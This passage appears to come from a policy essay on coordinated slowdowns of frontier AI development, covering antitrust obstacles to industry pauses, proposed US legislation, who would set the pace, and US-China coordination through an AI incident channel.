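Felstead doubts that safety would be a good defence even if a court considered the reasons. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might see AI differently, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

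Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which frontier models are tested for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume after fixing the problem and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme.

| Version | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Any company can carry on |
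| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Medium, because one company's failed test still restricts its competitors | Depends on the auditor's access and judgement |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High; a court may treat it as automatically illegal | The companies' lawyers may not let them sign |

A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but in a lawsuit they would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. The middle version is promising because METR already has staff inside Anthropic. Other developers could admit METR under their own contracts, but METR would need the power to trigger a pause, which it doesn't have at Anthropic.

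Felstead suggests two ways to reduce the legal risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a public inquiry into cooperation between competitors, could explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright, though others could still sue. Alternatively, Congress could require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Amodei's speed limit would have the same advantage if Congress passed it. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

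According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to controlling the pace of development because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill that limits the pace of AI development would also need either the signature of a president who has promised not to stifle AI or enough votes to override his veto.

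### Who sets the pace?

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Preserving those advantages makes the plan easier for leading companies and the US government to accept, but it worries people who think those companies and that government already have too much power.

The design of a limit determines whether it protects the leaders. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both stop for three months, the leader is still six months ahead. If only models above a certain level of ability have to wait, the second developer can use the time to catch up. The plans also differ over who would choose the design.

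| Plan | Who sets the pace | Who may lose out | Effect on the leaders' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause (June) | The participating developers and whoever settles their disputes | Participants that are behind | Preserves their lead over other participants |
| Coordination between democracies (September) | Democratic countries' companies and governments | Chinese developers, and countries with little say in the rules | Intended to preserve the US lead |
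| White House accord (September) | Each company for itself | People harmed if a company goes too fast | Little, since there is no speed limit |
| Legal speed limit (November) | Congress and a regulator | Smaller developers, if they face the same wait | Preserves it if everyone waits, narrows it if only the most advanced do |

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' behaviour. But he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's best answer is to propose a law, since a regulator could then overrule Anthropic. The November outline goes further than the bill leaked in October. It treats federal rules mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that obeyed those rules could still be liable for harm caused by their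 carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, but still considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic could reduce suspicion by giving up some of its lead. Amodei says his race to the top works best for the leading company, but he acknowledges in a note to the November essay that it "still works to some extent" for one that isn't. So Anthropic could slow down by more than six weeks and still keep some of its influence over the industry. The main argument against this is that less careful developers might then set the pace.

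Countries outside the coalition of democracies have a different complaint. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei's June policy essay, argues that the dangers he describes are too large for one group of countries to govern. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying what developers do, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks helping to set the standards. Under this proposal, a body with wider membership would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei can reply that his coalition would be open to new members and that he also wants talks with authoritarian governments. But later members would be joining under rules that others had written. A UN process would be fairer to them but probably slower, and the countries with frontier developers could refuse to take part.

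People who want a full halt have a further objection, since they think nobody can yet build superintelligence safely at any speed.

### The United States and China

Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. Democratic countries may not have that long if they slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. If American developers worked at half speed instead, China would take a year to catch up, but the Americans would still be only six months behind their original schedule.

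To get the full year or two and keep the US lead, Amodei therefore needs either China's cooperation or a larger lead. He is seeking both, but the three bills he now backs, which are meant to restrain China's progress, may make China less willing to cooperate.

In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said a few days later that he hadn't wanted to do much with China, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who is confident of winning has little reason to accept a limit, and the same is true of a country that the limit would keep behind.

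The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

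Even a simple communication channel could prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company by mistake, the US government could use the channel to quickly say that it hadn't ordered the attack and to help stop it. China would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Logs from the company that ran the agents would make the explanation more convincing, but the company might not want a foreign government to see them.

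This kind of exchange is much easier than slowing down, because neither country has to give up any of its position. But a channel for incidents can't reveal a secret training run. To slow down, the two governments would need to agree on which training runs to limit, what inspectors could see and what would happen after a violation. They would also have to write the agreement down, because each needs to know exactly what the other has promised before accusing it of cheating.
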